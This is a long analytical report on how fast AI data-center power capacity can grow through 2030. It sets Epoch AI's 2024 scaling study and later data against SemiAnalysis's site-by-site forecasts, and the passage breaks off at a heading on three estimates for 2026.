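# How fast AI data-center capacity can grow: the main estimates through 2030

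## What a growth-rate estimate measures

AI data-center capacity is the electrical power available to the buildings that house AI chips. Analysts usually measure it in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly what a million American homes use. Power is a better measure than the number of buildings or chips, because buildings vary widely in size and chip designs change every year or two, but every chip needs electricity. Estimates of how fast capacity can grow help utilities decide what to build, and help predict how large an AI model anyone could train by 2030.

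Estimates of AI data-center capacity for the same year can differ several-fold. Some of the difference reflects disagreement about how quickly factories can make chips or grid operators can connect new sites, but much of it comes from definitions. Analysts may count the power used by the chips or by the whole building, and may cover the United States or the world.

### What has to be built

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings close together (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The buildings contain racks of servers, each with several AI chips, ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. The AI chips are either graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. The cooling units, a row of diesel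 backup generators and a substation that takes power from the grid are outside. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI looks for this outdoor equipment in satellite images to distinguish data centers from warehouses.

A working cluster needs a building, chips and power, which take very different lengths of time to produce, and the building is the quickest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years across the sites it covered. The one-year figure was a projection by xAI (now SpaceXAI) for its Colossus 2 site near Memphis, and it proved optimistic. Epoch AI had expected the site to pass 1 GW in February 2026, but in April it had only about half the computing capacity that Epoch AI then projected for July, which puts it well short of 1 GW. Smaller sites can be built faster. *What you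 need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a 140-megawatt xAI data center, powered by gas turbines, that came online in 122 days.

These durations depend on which events count as the start and end of a build. Epoch AI counts from visible land clearing and assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, the usual time for fitting out the interior and installing racks. Its analysts push that date back if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. A developer who counts from the land purchase, or only until the first rack is running, will report a different build time for the same site.

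Chip and power supplies take longer to expand if they need new plants. A chip factory typically takes two to three years to build, and a large gas-fired power plant takes four or more, including the wait for turbines. So a data center that breaks ground in early 2027 may well open in 2028, but a chip factory or gas plant started at the same time will probably supply nothing until 2029 or later. Estimates for the next two years therefore depend on factories and power plants that already exist or are well under way, plus whatever generation developers can install on site. Estimates for 2030 can include much more new supply and are much more open to dispute.

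### From a chip to a power plant

The power figure per chip rises as more of the surrounding equipment is counted. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, starts with Nvidia's H100, a chip with a maximum sustained draw of 700 watts. Adding the chip's share of the rest of its server brings the figure to 1,275 watts, and adding its share of the cluster's storage, management servers and network switches brings it to 1,389 watts. A cluster of 20,480 such chips therefore needs 28.4 megawatts (MW), where 1,000 MW is one gigawatt.

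That 28.4 MW is *IT power*, the power that the servers, storage and network equipment draw. SemiAnalysis calls it critical IT power. *Facility power* also includes cooling and the losses in converting electricity from grid voltage to the voltage the servers use. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE. Patel and colleagues used a PUE of 1.25, so the example cluster needs about 35.6 MW of facility power at full load.

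Average consumption is lower than either full-load figure because servers don't run at full load all the time. At 80% utilization, the example draws an average of 28 to 29 MW from the grid, which nearly equals its IT power only because 0.8 times 1.25 is 1. Over a year, it uses about 249,000 megawatt-hours. Energy agencies often publish annual totals like this, which can be converted to average power by dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year. One terawatt-hour (TWh, a million megawatt-hours) a year is an average of about 0.114 GW. Any comparison of this average with capacity has to allow for the servers' idle time.

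Utilities care about facility power, but the grid needs more generating capacity than that. A power plant's *nameplate capacity* is its maximum rated output. Its *accredited capacity* is the part that grid planners count on when supply is tightest, which for a solar farm may be a small fraction of nameplate. Planners also hold a reserve above expected peak demand in case plants fail or demand exceeds the forecast.

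The whole conversion for one gigawatt of IT power is then:

- 1 GW of IT power × 1.25 = 1.25 GW of facility power
- 1.25 GW of facility power × 1.20 (a 20% reserve) = 1.5 GW of accredited generation

If the plants were credited with 80% of their nameplate capacity, for example, the grid would need nearly 1.9 GW of nameplate capacity. The 1.25 ratio of facility power to IT power is a middling value. Unless it has better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes that total facility power at peak is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 times for everyone else. With those ratios, the same gigawatt needs between 1.44 and 1.68 GW of accredited generation. Two people discussing "a gigawatt data center" can therefore differ by half in how much generating capacity they think it requires.

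### One build-out, several numbers

In January 2026 Epoch AI published two power totals for the world's AI chips, eight days apart. The first was "over 10 gigawatts", as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The second was about 30 GW. The totals are compatible because they cover different equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only the rated power of the chips. For the larger figure, Epoch AI multiplied chip power by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server and the building.

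The multiplier of 2.5 may be slightly high. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to get IT power, so 2.5 implies another 44% for cooling and losses, more than its usual 20 or 40%. With the usual allowances, the total would be 25 to 29 GW. The total also includes chips that have been sold but aren't running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and operation, so about a fifth of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 would not yet have been running.

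*Installed capacity* is the total in operation on a given date, while *annual additions* are the amount that comes into operation during a year. The two are easy to confuse when capacity doubles every year, because each year's additions then equal the total at the start of that year. The quarterly shipments that Epoch AI lists through the end of 2024 add up to roughly 5 GW of chip power, or about 13 GW of facility power. The total grew from 13 to 30 GW in 2025, an addition of about 17 GW, again counting chips when they are sold.

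A growth-rate estimate also depends on which countries it covers. Epoch AI attributed about 75% of the computing power in a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. AI also still accounts for less than half of data-center electricity use. The research firm Gartner expects data centers worldwide to use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 31% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

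| What is counted (end of 2025 unless stated) | GW | Working |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone, world | 12 | 30 ÷ 2.5 |
| AI, IT power, world | 21 | 12 × 1.74 |
| AI, facility power, world | 30 | Epoch AI's total |
| AI, average draw, world | 18–24 | 60–80% of 30 |
| AI, facility power, United States | about 22 | 75% of 30 |
| AI, facility power added during 2025, world | about 17 | 30 − 13 |
| All data centers, average draw, world, 2026 | 64 | 565 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours |

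All but the last row describe the same chips.

A *forecast* is a claim about what companies will build, while a *ceiling* is the most that one limit would allow if everything else were available. Suppose that chip factories could supply 40 GW of data centers in some year and makers of electrical equipment could supply 25 GW. Both ceilings may be correct, but they shouldn't be averaged, because the lower one sets the limit. A forecast for that year should be 25 GW or less, since a lack of customers or financing could limit construction further. Ostrovsky's article gives a ceiling for the US grid, which could free up 76 GW if data centers cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak hours. The article also extrapolates that US AI data centers will reach 100 GW by the end of the decade "if the trend continues".

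Some estimates measure the *project pipeline*, the data centers that companies have announced or started but not yet opened. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), a report from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, counts over 23 GW of IT capacity under construction worldwide, for data centers of every kind. Announced plans are much larger but much less certain to be built. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects operators to achieve only about 25% of the power they have planned for giant sites. A total of announced plans is therefore neither a forecast nor a ceiling, and it needs a heavy discount before anyone compares it with the capacity of working data centers.

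### Where capacity stood in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The largest was Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW of IT power, followed by the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, at 1,037 MW. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed New Carlisle as the largest and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Under current plans, New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW in 2028, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin 2,263 MW.

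Epoch AI infers most of these figures. Where it knows the type and number of chips at a site, it uses them and the power per server to calculate the site's capacity. Otherwise, its analysts count the cooling units in satellite images, measure their fans and estimate how much heat the units could remove. Epoch AI estimates that the result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has a capacity between 700 and 1,400 MW. Across 99 sites, these errors partly cancel unless the cooling model consistently overestimates or underestimates capacity.

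Incomplete coverage is the bigger problem. Epoch AI estimated on December 3 that its database held 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Dividing the tracked total by 46% gives a world stock of about 34 GW of IT power, or 44 GW of facility power. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead gives 26 to 68 GW of facility power. These calculations assume that the missing data centers get as much computing per watt as the tracked ones. They probably get less, because the database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and most older chips are elsewhere. That would put the true facility figure above 44 GW.

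Chip sales give a similar estimate. If the 30 GW of late 2025 kept doubling yearly, chips sold by the end of November 2026 would need about 57 GW, and with a quarter's lag just under 50 GW would be running. This is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI's coverage estimate also relies on its chip-sales data. Gartner's figures provide a more independent check. AI servers at 31% of 565 TWh would draw an average of 20 GW over 2026, before cooling. If facility power grew from about 24 GW to 44 GW during the year, with average use at 70%, IT equipment would draw about 18 GW. The two results agree fairly well. A world total of 45 to 50 GW of facility power seems reasonable for late 2026, with a real chance that it is off by a third or more.

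The US figure is less certain. Applying the 75% share to 44 GW gives about 33 GW, and the coverage interval alone gives a range of 19 to 51 GW. The share comes from a dataset that, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), captured only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Gartner puts the electricity use of dedicated AI data centers in the US at about 68 TWh in 2026, an average of less than 8 GW, though that category presumably leaves out AI servers in mixed-use buildings. According to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, put US AI capacity at about 5 GW. Epoch AI's chip count for the end of that year implies around four times as much, a gap too large for a few months of growth to explain. Anyone using a US growth rate needs to know which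 of these baselines it starts from.

### Why computing capacity grows faster than gigawatts

Growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing capacity because newer chips do more operations per watt. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak performance. Epoch AI measures performance in peak 8-bit operations per second, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's shipment data, Nvidia's A100 provides about 0.8 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of chip power, and its successor, the H100, provides about 1.4. Google's TPU v5e provides 0.9, and its successor, the v6e, provides 2.4.

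Growth in computing capacity is growth in power multiplied by growth in computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site doubles every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven, which means they grow 2.3 and 3.3 times a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an improvement in computing per watt of about 43% a year, close to the 40% estimate.

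OpenAI, for example, disclosed that the power of its computing fleet rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, a nine- to tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold over the same period, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Computing per watt therefore improved by about a third a year, slightly less than the industry trend, though rounding in the 0.2 GW figure could explain the difference.

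H100-equivalents are based on chips' published specifications, and real workloads may gain less from a new chip than those specifications imply. Long-range conversions between H100-equivalents and power are also sensitive to the assumed efficiency trend. Computing per watt rises 3.8-fold in four years at 40% a year, but only 2.9-fold at 30%. A forecaster who sets a target for computing capacity in 2030 and works back to the power needed would get about a third more gigawatts with the slower rate, even with the same assumptions about power plants, chip factories and construction crews.

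## Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling through 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic public attempt to estimate how far physical limits would let AI training grow by the end of the decade. The study is about *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Every operation takes energy, so growth in training compute depends partly on how many gigawatts of power are available.

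By 2024, the training compute of the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption (twofold) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold) at their peaks. Meta had just trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the trend continued for six more years, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4, which had used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

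Epoch AI examined whether power, chip production, data or latency (the delays in passing results between chips) might stop the trend. For each, its researchers estimated the largest training run possible in 2030 if everything else were available. All their ranges are 80% confidence intervals. The researchers left open whether any company would want to pay for such a run.

### Power

Epoch AI multiplied the H100's 700 watts by 1.96 for the rest of the cluster and by 1.2 for cooling and losses, which gives about 1,700 watts per chip, close to what SemiAnalysis's figures imply. Meta's 16,000 chips therefore needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but three trends would reduce the power it needed:

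- Chips would do 1.28 times as many operations per watt each year, or about 4 times as many by 2030.
- Developers would train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the operations per watt.
- Training runs would lengthen by 20% a year, spreading the work over about 3 times as many days.

Together these come to a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the power of Meta's cluster, or roughly 6 GW.

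Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even at 5 GW, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take more than 300 days. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus called Stargate that might need 5 GW by 2030. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find. For comparison, the data centers in Northern Virginia, the biggest US hub, together had 5 GW and might reach 10 GW by 2030.

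A developer could get more power by spreading one training run over a network of campuses. The estimate for that case starts with the average consumption of all US data centers, about 20 GW. Since data centers use perhaps 40 to 60% of their rated capacity, total capacity was about 40 GW, of which AI accounted for only 3 GW. The rest of the calculation is short:

- All US data centers in 2030: 40 GW growing 15% a year for six years ≈ 90 GW
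- Data centers for other uses: 37 GW growing 8% a year ≈ 60 GW
- Left for AI: 90 − 60 = 30 GW
- Available to one training run: 30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

The 33% is the largest share of AI capacity that one company might hold, and the 80% is the share of that capacity it might use for training. Accounting for uncertainty in all the inputs gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

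This calculation depends heavily on how fast total capacity grows, because AI gets whatever the other uses leave. Epoch AI considered growth of 10 to 30% a year plausible. With the other inputs unchanged, 10% would leave about 12 GW for AI and 30% would leave about 134 GW. The central value of 15% came mostly from forecasts by utilities and banks. It was lower than the 20% a year that SemiAnalysis had recorded for 2019 to 2023, and less than half the 32% a year that developers were planning for 2024 and 2025. The central case therefore assumed that capacity growth would slow while AI demand was rising quickly.

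The 33% share was a guess about Google. Epoch AI estimated that Google held the equivalent of 400,000 to 1.4 million H100s at the start of 2024, out of 1.5 to 3.5 million worldwide. The 80% came from a rule of thumb that a developer uses about as much compute to run its models as to train them. If training compute quadruples every year, running last year's models takes a quarter of this year's total. That leaves 75% for training, which Epoch AI put at "about 80%".

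Epoch AI also considered what developers could do if they paid for new power plants themselves. It estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it served, which a developer could afford. The United States had built on this scale before, adding a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. But new transmission lines took about ten years, connecting a power plant to the grid took five on average, and obtaining transformers could take two. To be cautious, Epoch AI therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast.

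### Chips

To make an AI chip, a factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Each die goes into a package alongside stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's dies and packages them with a process called CoWoS. Packaging and HBM were scarce, but TSMC had ample capacity to make wafers. A wafer yields about 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would need about 71,000 wafers, only 5% of what TSMC could make with that generation of technology.

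TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main memory supplier, expected demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow by 60% a year. An analyst firm forecast 45% annual growth in the volume of memory produced. Epoch AI used these figures to project that the number of GPU dies made each year would grow by 30 to 100% annually, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last. At these rates, the computing capacity added each year would be 1.9 to 2.9 times the amount added the year before.

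Epoch AI then made nearly the same assumptions as it had for power: one developer would have 10 to 40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of them for training. The median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. That would support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If a developer can put 26% of the world's chips into one run, using 100 million implies a world stock of nearly 400 million, about 150 times the stock at the start of 2024.

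In the study, power looked like a tighter limit than chip supply. If chips become four times as efficient, each H100-equivalent will need about 425 watts, so 100 million of them would need about 42 GW. The study's central estimate of the power available to one training run was 8 GW, enough for only about 19 million.

### Data and latency

Larger models need more training data. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), against 15 trillion in the largest known training dataset. Under a standard rule called Chinchilla scaling, a model should be trained on 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. So 500 trillion tokens would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion, or about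 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could perhaps triple the supply of data. After allowing for data quality and repeated use, Epoch AI's range was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The estimate excluded text written by AI models. Training on such text might remove the data limit but could double the compute needed.

Latency limits how much training fits into a fixed number of months, however many chips a developer has. A model processes its data in batches and has to finish each batch before it starts the next. Within a batch, the computation passes through the model's layers in order, forward and then back, and the chips exchange results at every step. Each layer takes a few hundred microseconds per batch, and larger models have more layers and need more batches. Bigger batches help up to a point. Epoch AI put the limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP,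 assuming that developers could enlarge their batches as models grew. Faster connections between chips could raise the limit further.

### Combining the limits

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, network of campuses | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
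| Data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

Each of these estimates is a ceiling, so the lowest one sets the overall limit. Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a probability distribution and ran a simulation that drew values from all of them. For power, it compared the best single campus with the best network of campuses, checked that the links between campuses could carry enough data, and kept whichever option allowed more training. It also correlated related inputs. For instance, it set a correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data-center power and growth in chip production, because investors who buy more chips would probably pay for more power too.

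Epoch AI concluded that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would "likely be feasible" by 2030, with power the tightest limit and chips next. That size is exactly what the fourfold trend predicts, and it is also the geometric midpoint of the range of run sizes that power would allow. If that range is roughly symmetrical, power alone had about an even chance of stopping the trend short of its 2030 value, so "likely" was generous.

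### The record by late 2026

The study's estimate of US power for AI was much too low. It projected growth from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, or 47% a year, which would have meant about 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's later data suggest about 33 GW, so the United States may have reached the study's central figure for 2030 about four years early. Even the low end of the later range, 19 GW, is twice the projection. Gartner's narrower count of dedicated AI data centers implies about 11 GW if they run at 70% of capacity, which is still a little above the projection.

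Campuses have also grown faster than the low end of the study's range implied. In early November 2026, New Carlisle had just over 1 GW of IT power and Colossus 2 had just under 1 GW. Epoch AI put OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW, or about 1 GW with cooling. In August 2024, the largest single site had 237 MW, according to Epoch AI. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every ten months, the first 5 GW campus will open in 2028, but it's too early to say whether that will happen. Stargate has become a group of seven US sites, which Epoch AI expects to exceed 9 GW in total by 2029. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater will each have about 5 million H100-equivalents when complete, around a quarter of what the 2030 training run would need.

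Hardware efficiency has improved by about 40% a year, faster than the 28% the study assumed. Over six years that is a 7.5-fold gain instead of a 4.4-fold one, so each gigawatt would support 1.7 times as much training. The assumed growth in the length of training runs now looks too high, and Epoch AI used a slower rate when it returned to the subject with EPRI in 2025.

Chip production has been in the upper half of the projected range. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the study's rates imply growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold. If chips got 44% faster each year, their number must have grown by about 74% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and it would have to slightly more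 than double each year after that to reach 400 million by the end of 2029.

These sales figures are estimates too. Epoch AI derives them from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and the press, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They don't show whether packaging or memory has been the tighter limit, but they do show that Nvidia isn't the only source of growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about as much computing capacity as the whole world had at the start of 2024. Growth may have slowed recently, though the evidence is weak and the dip could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 2024 study had no separate limit for EUV machines, the lithography tools that print the finest layers of advanced chips,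 and they could constrain production later in the decade.

The study's estimate of the share of computing capacity that one developer could put into a single training run was far too high, at least for now. Its guess about Google's chips was reasonable, since Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But about half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably uses less than half. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating capacity. Epoch AI found in 2025 that AI power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and running models for users. At that split, OpenAI's training would use 3 to 5% of the world's capacity, or at most 7% of US capacity, compared with the study's 26%.

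Developers may be able to concentrate more of their chips on one run than they usually do, and the leaders' shares of the world's computing capacity are rising. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% of that capacity. If their capacity quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years. The 26% figure could therefore still be about right for 2030.

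The study's two largest errors have nearly cancelled out so far. Under its growth rate and shares, the best-supplied developer would have about 2.5 GW for one training run at the end of 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW in total by then. If a third of that went to one run, the run would have just under 2 GW. The projection for a single run therefore looks sound, partly by luck, even though the projection for the whole country was several times too low.

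Training compute has grown roughly as the study projected. Epoch AI estimates that it has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when the study's trend implied less than 2 × 10²⁶. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times larger than Grok 4's, and fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach that size in late 2029. Companies now disclose little about their newest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trend has held since Grok 4. The data and latency limits remain untested, because the smallest run that either was expected to prevent is more than 100 times the size of Grok 4's.

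Epoch AI estimated that hardware for the 2030 training run would cost about $200 billion. The study left open whether investors would spend that much, but suggested that a model earning over $20 billion in its first year might persuade them. Investors have since been willing to spend on that scale. By 2026 the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI. Further growth will be harder to pay for. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

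The study's treatment of on-site generation is harder to judge. In 2024 companies were mostly buying the output of existing nuclear plants and solar farms, and Epoch AI thought that campuses above about 3 GW would have to draw on the grid. It mentioned that developers could build gas plants but left them out of its main estimate. xAI has since shown how quickly a data center can start on its own gas turbines. The University of Houston reports that utilities increasingly require hyperscalers to bring their own power or a firm supply contract before connecting them. These developments make the study's focus on utility forecasts look too narrow. Whether on-site plants can supply campuses of several gigawatts by 2030 depends on equipment deliveries over the next few years.

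### How Epoch AI changed its view of power

Epoch AI still considered power the main obstacle in the spring of 2025. *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, published by PYMNTS, reported Epoch AI's projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Epoch AI expected companies to find the chips and the money more easily than the power. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI projected that the largest training run would need 4 to 16 GW by 2030, a range that includes the 2024 study's figures of 6 GW and 8 GW.

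Epoch AI's position changed later in 2025. In an October report, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov worked out how a 10 GW training run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. They expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. The 2024 study had instead treated a network as the way around the limits of one campus. In December, four other Epoch AI researchers argued that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". The 2024 study had already made part of that argument, describing power as more "malleable" than chip production because the energy industry is less concentrated and had expanded by 100 GW before.

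By May 2026 Epoch AI was more concerned about money and the total supply of chips. Leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's computing capacity. Once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

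Other analysts still consider energy the main constraint. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble delivering it. The 2024 study warned of much the same problem with transmission lines, grid connections and transformers.

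## SemiAnalysis's site-by-site forecast and the dispute over 2026

SemiAnalysis forecasts data-center capacity by estimating how many megawatts each site will have in each quarter and adding up the results, whereas Epoch AI's 2024 study started from national totals and growth rates. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 21 GW during the year. It publicly rejected other analysts' prediction that up to half of the capacity planned for 2026 would open late.

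### How SemiAnalysis builds its forecast

SemiAnalysis sells a database, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, that covers over 5,000 data centers. The firm's analysts estimate each one's IT power from property records, electricity use, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. They separate sites that a company builds for itself from *colocation* sites, where it rents space from a specialist landlord.

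The firm also estimates demand by forecasting how many AI chips each large buyer will receive and multiplying that number by the power needed per chip. Comparing this demand with the buildings under development shows which companies will be short of space. If a company has ordered chips that need 3 GW but its buildings will supply only 2 GW, it must rent more capacity or leave chips in storage.

The hardest part is predicting when a site will open. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis does this. Its software monitors thousands of local government and utility websites for new filings, which analysts compare with recent satellite images. They also order images of particular sites on particular days, visit some sites in person and follow local opposition groups on social media.

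SemiAnalysis considers a project much less risky once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a power source and permits. It assumes that projects at an earlier stage will open in 2028 or later, whatever date the developer has announced. More than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data center, so SemiAnalysis gives little weight to an unknown developer's announcement in 2025 that a site will open in 2026.

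Satellite images can reveal delays that company statements leave out, as they did at a data center in New Jersey. In March 2025 the developer, DataOne, planned to deliver 25 MW to the cloud company Nebius by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The building's shell went up very quickly. In September an executive said that the first 50 MW were almost ready, but images from that month showed only enough cooling units for 25 MW. Crews were still installing the rest in mid-December, so the site ended the year with about a quarter of the promised capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 to 11 months instead of the planned four, which is still very fast for the industry.

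### The forecast through 2030

Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect the US build-out to go "from +21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". The wording leaves open whether 84 GW is the amount added in 2030 alone or the total added from 2026 through 2030. The difference is large:

| | 84 GW added in 2030 | 84 GW added in 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Average added per year, 2027–2030 | about 54 GW | about 16 GW |
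| Total added, 2026–2030 | about 240 GW | 84 GW |
| Installed in the US at the end of 2030 | about 280 GW | about 130 GW |

The middle column assumes that annual additions grow 41% every year. The last row starts from about 45 GW at the end of 2025, the total implied by Goldman Sachs's US forecast.

The 84 GW figure is much more likely to be annual than a five-year total. If it were a five-year total, construction would have to fall after 2026, but Ontiveros and colleagues describe a record build-out that keeps accelerating. They also expect the market for on-site power equipment at US data centers to pass 50 GW a year by 2029, which makes no sense if the data centers add only 16 GW a year. Reading the figure as annual makes SemiAnalysis's forecast far higher than others. BloombergNEF's *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook*, for example, puts US installed capacity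 in 2030 at 118 GW.

It is also unclear whether the 21 and 84 GW figures are IT power or facility power. Ontiveros and colleagues compare the data centers' "gross power demand" with the grid's capacity, which suggests facility power, but SemiAnalysis's database forecasts IT power. If the figures are IT power, the corresponding facility figures are about 26 and 105 GW.

In an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said he expected the world to add about 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. When the interviewer asked why the 2028 figure was only 80 GW, Patel called that his "upper bound". He said chip production responds slowly to demand because even the suppliers of mirrors for EUV machines have to expand first.

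Patel also said that about 70% of new AI capacity, measured in watts, was going to the United States. Seventy percent of 30 GW is 21 GW, the same as SemiAnalysis's US figure for 2026. This further supports the annual reading, although the US figure may include data centers that don't run AI. If the US share were still 70% in 2030, 84 GW in the US would mean 120 GW worldwide, a plausible continuation of Patel's series.

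These forecasts imply slower percentage growth than in 2025, when the world total more than doubled, according to Epoch AI's chip-sales data. Patel agreed that the world would have over 200 GW by the end of 2028, and he expected it to add 150 GW in 2026 through 2028. That implies a total of at least 50 GW at the start of 2026, with growth of about 60% in 2026 and 54% in 2028. Epoch AI's figure for facility power at the start of 2026 is much lower, at 30 GW. If that figure is right, Patel's additions would still double the world total in 2026.

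SemiAnalysis's method is much better suited to 2026 and 2027 than to 2030. Most of the buildings that will open in the next year are already visible in satellite images, but many of those for 2030 don't yet have permits, or even land. For the later years, the forecast relies on expected chip supply and on how much AI companies are expected to earn from more computing capacity. Patel said it was hard to predict anything more than four years ahead. He also thought China might add 50 GW in 2029, about half of his world total for that year. If so, the US share would have to fall well below 70%, or the world total would have to be higher than he said.

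### Three estimates for 2026

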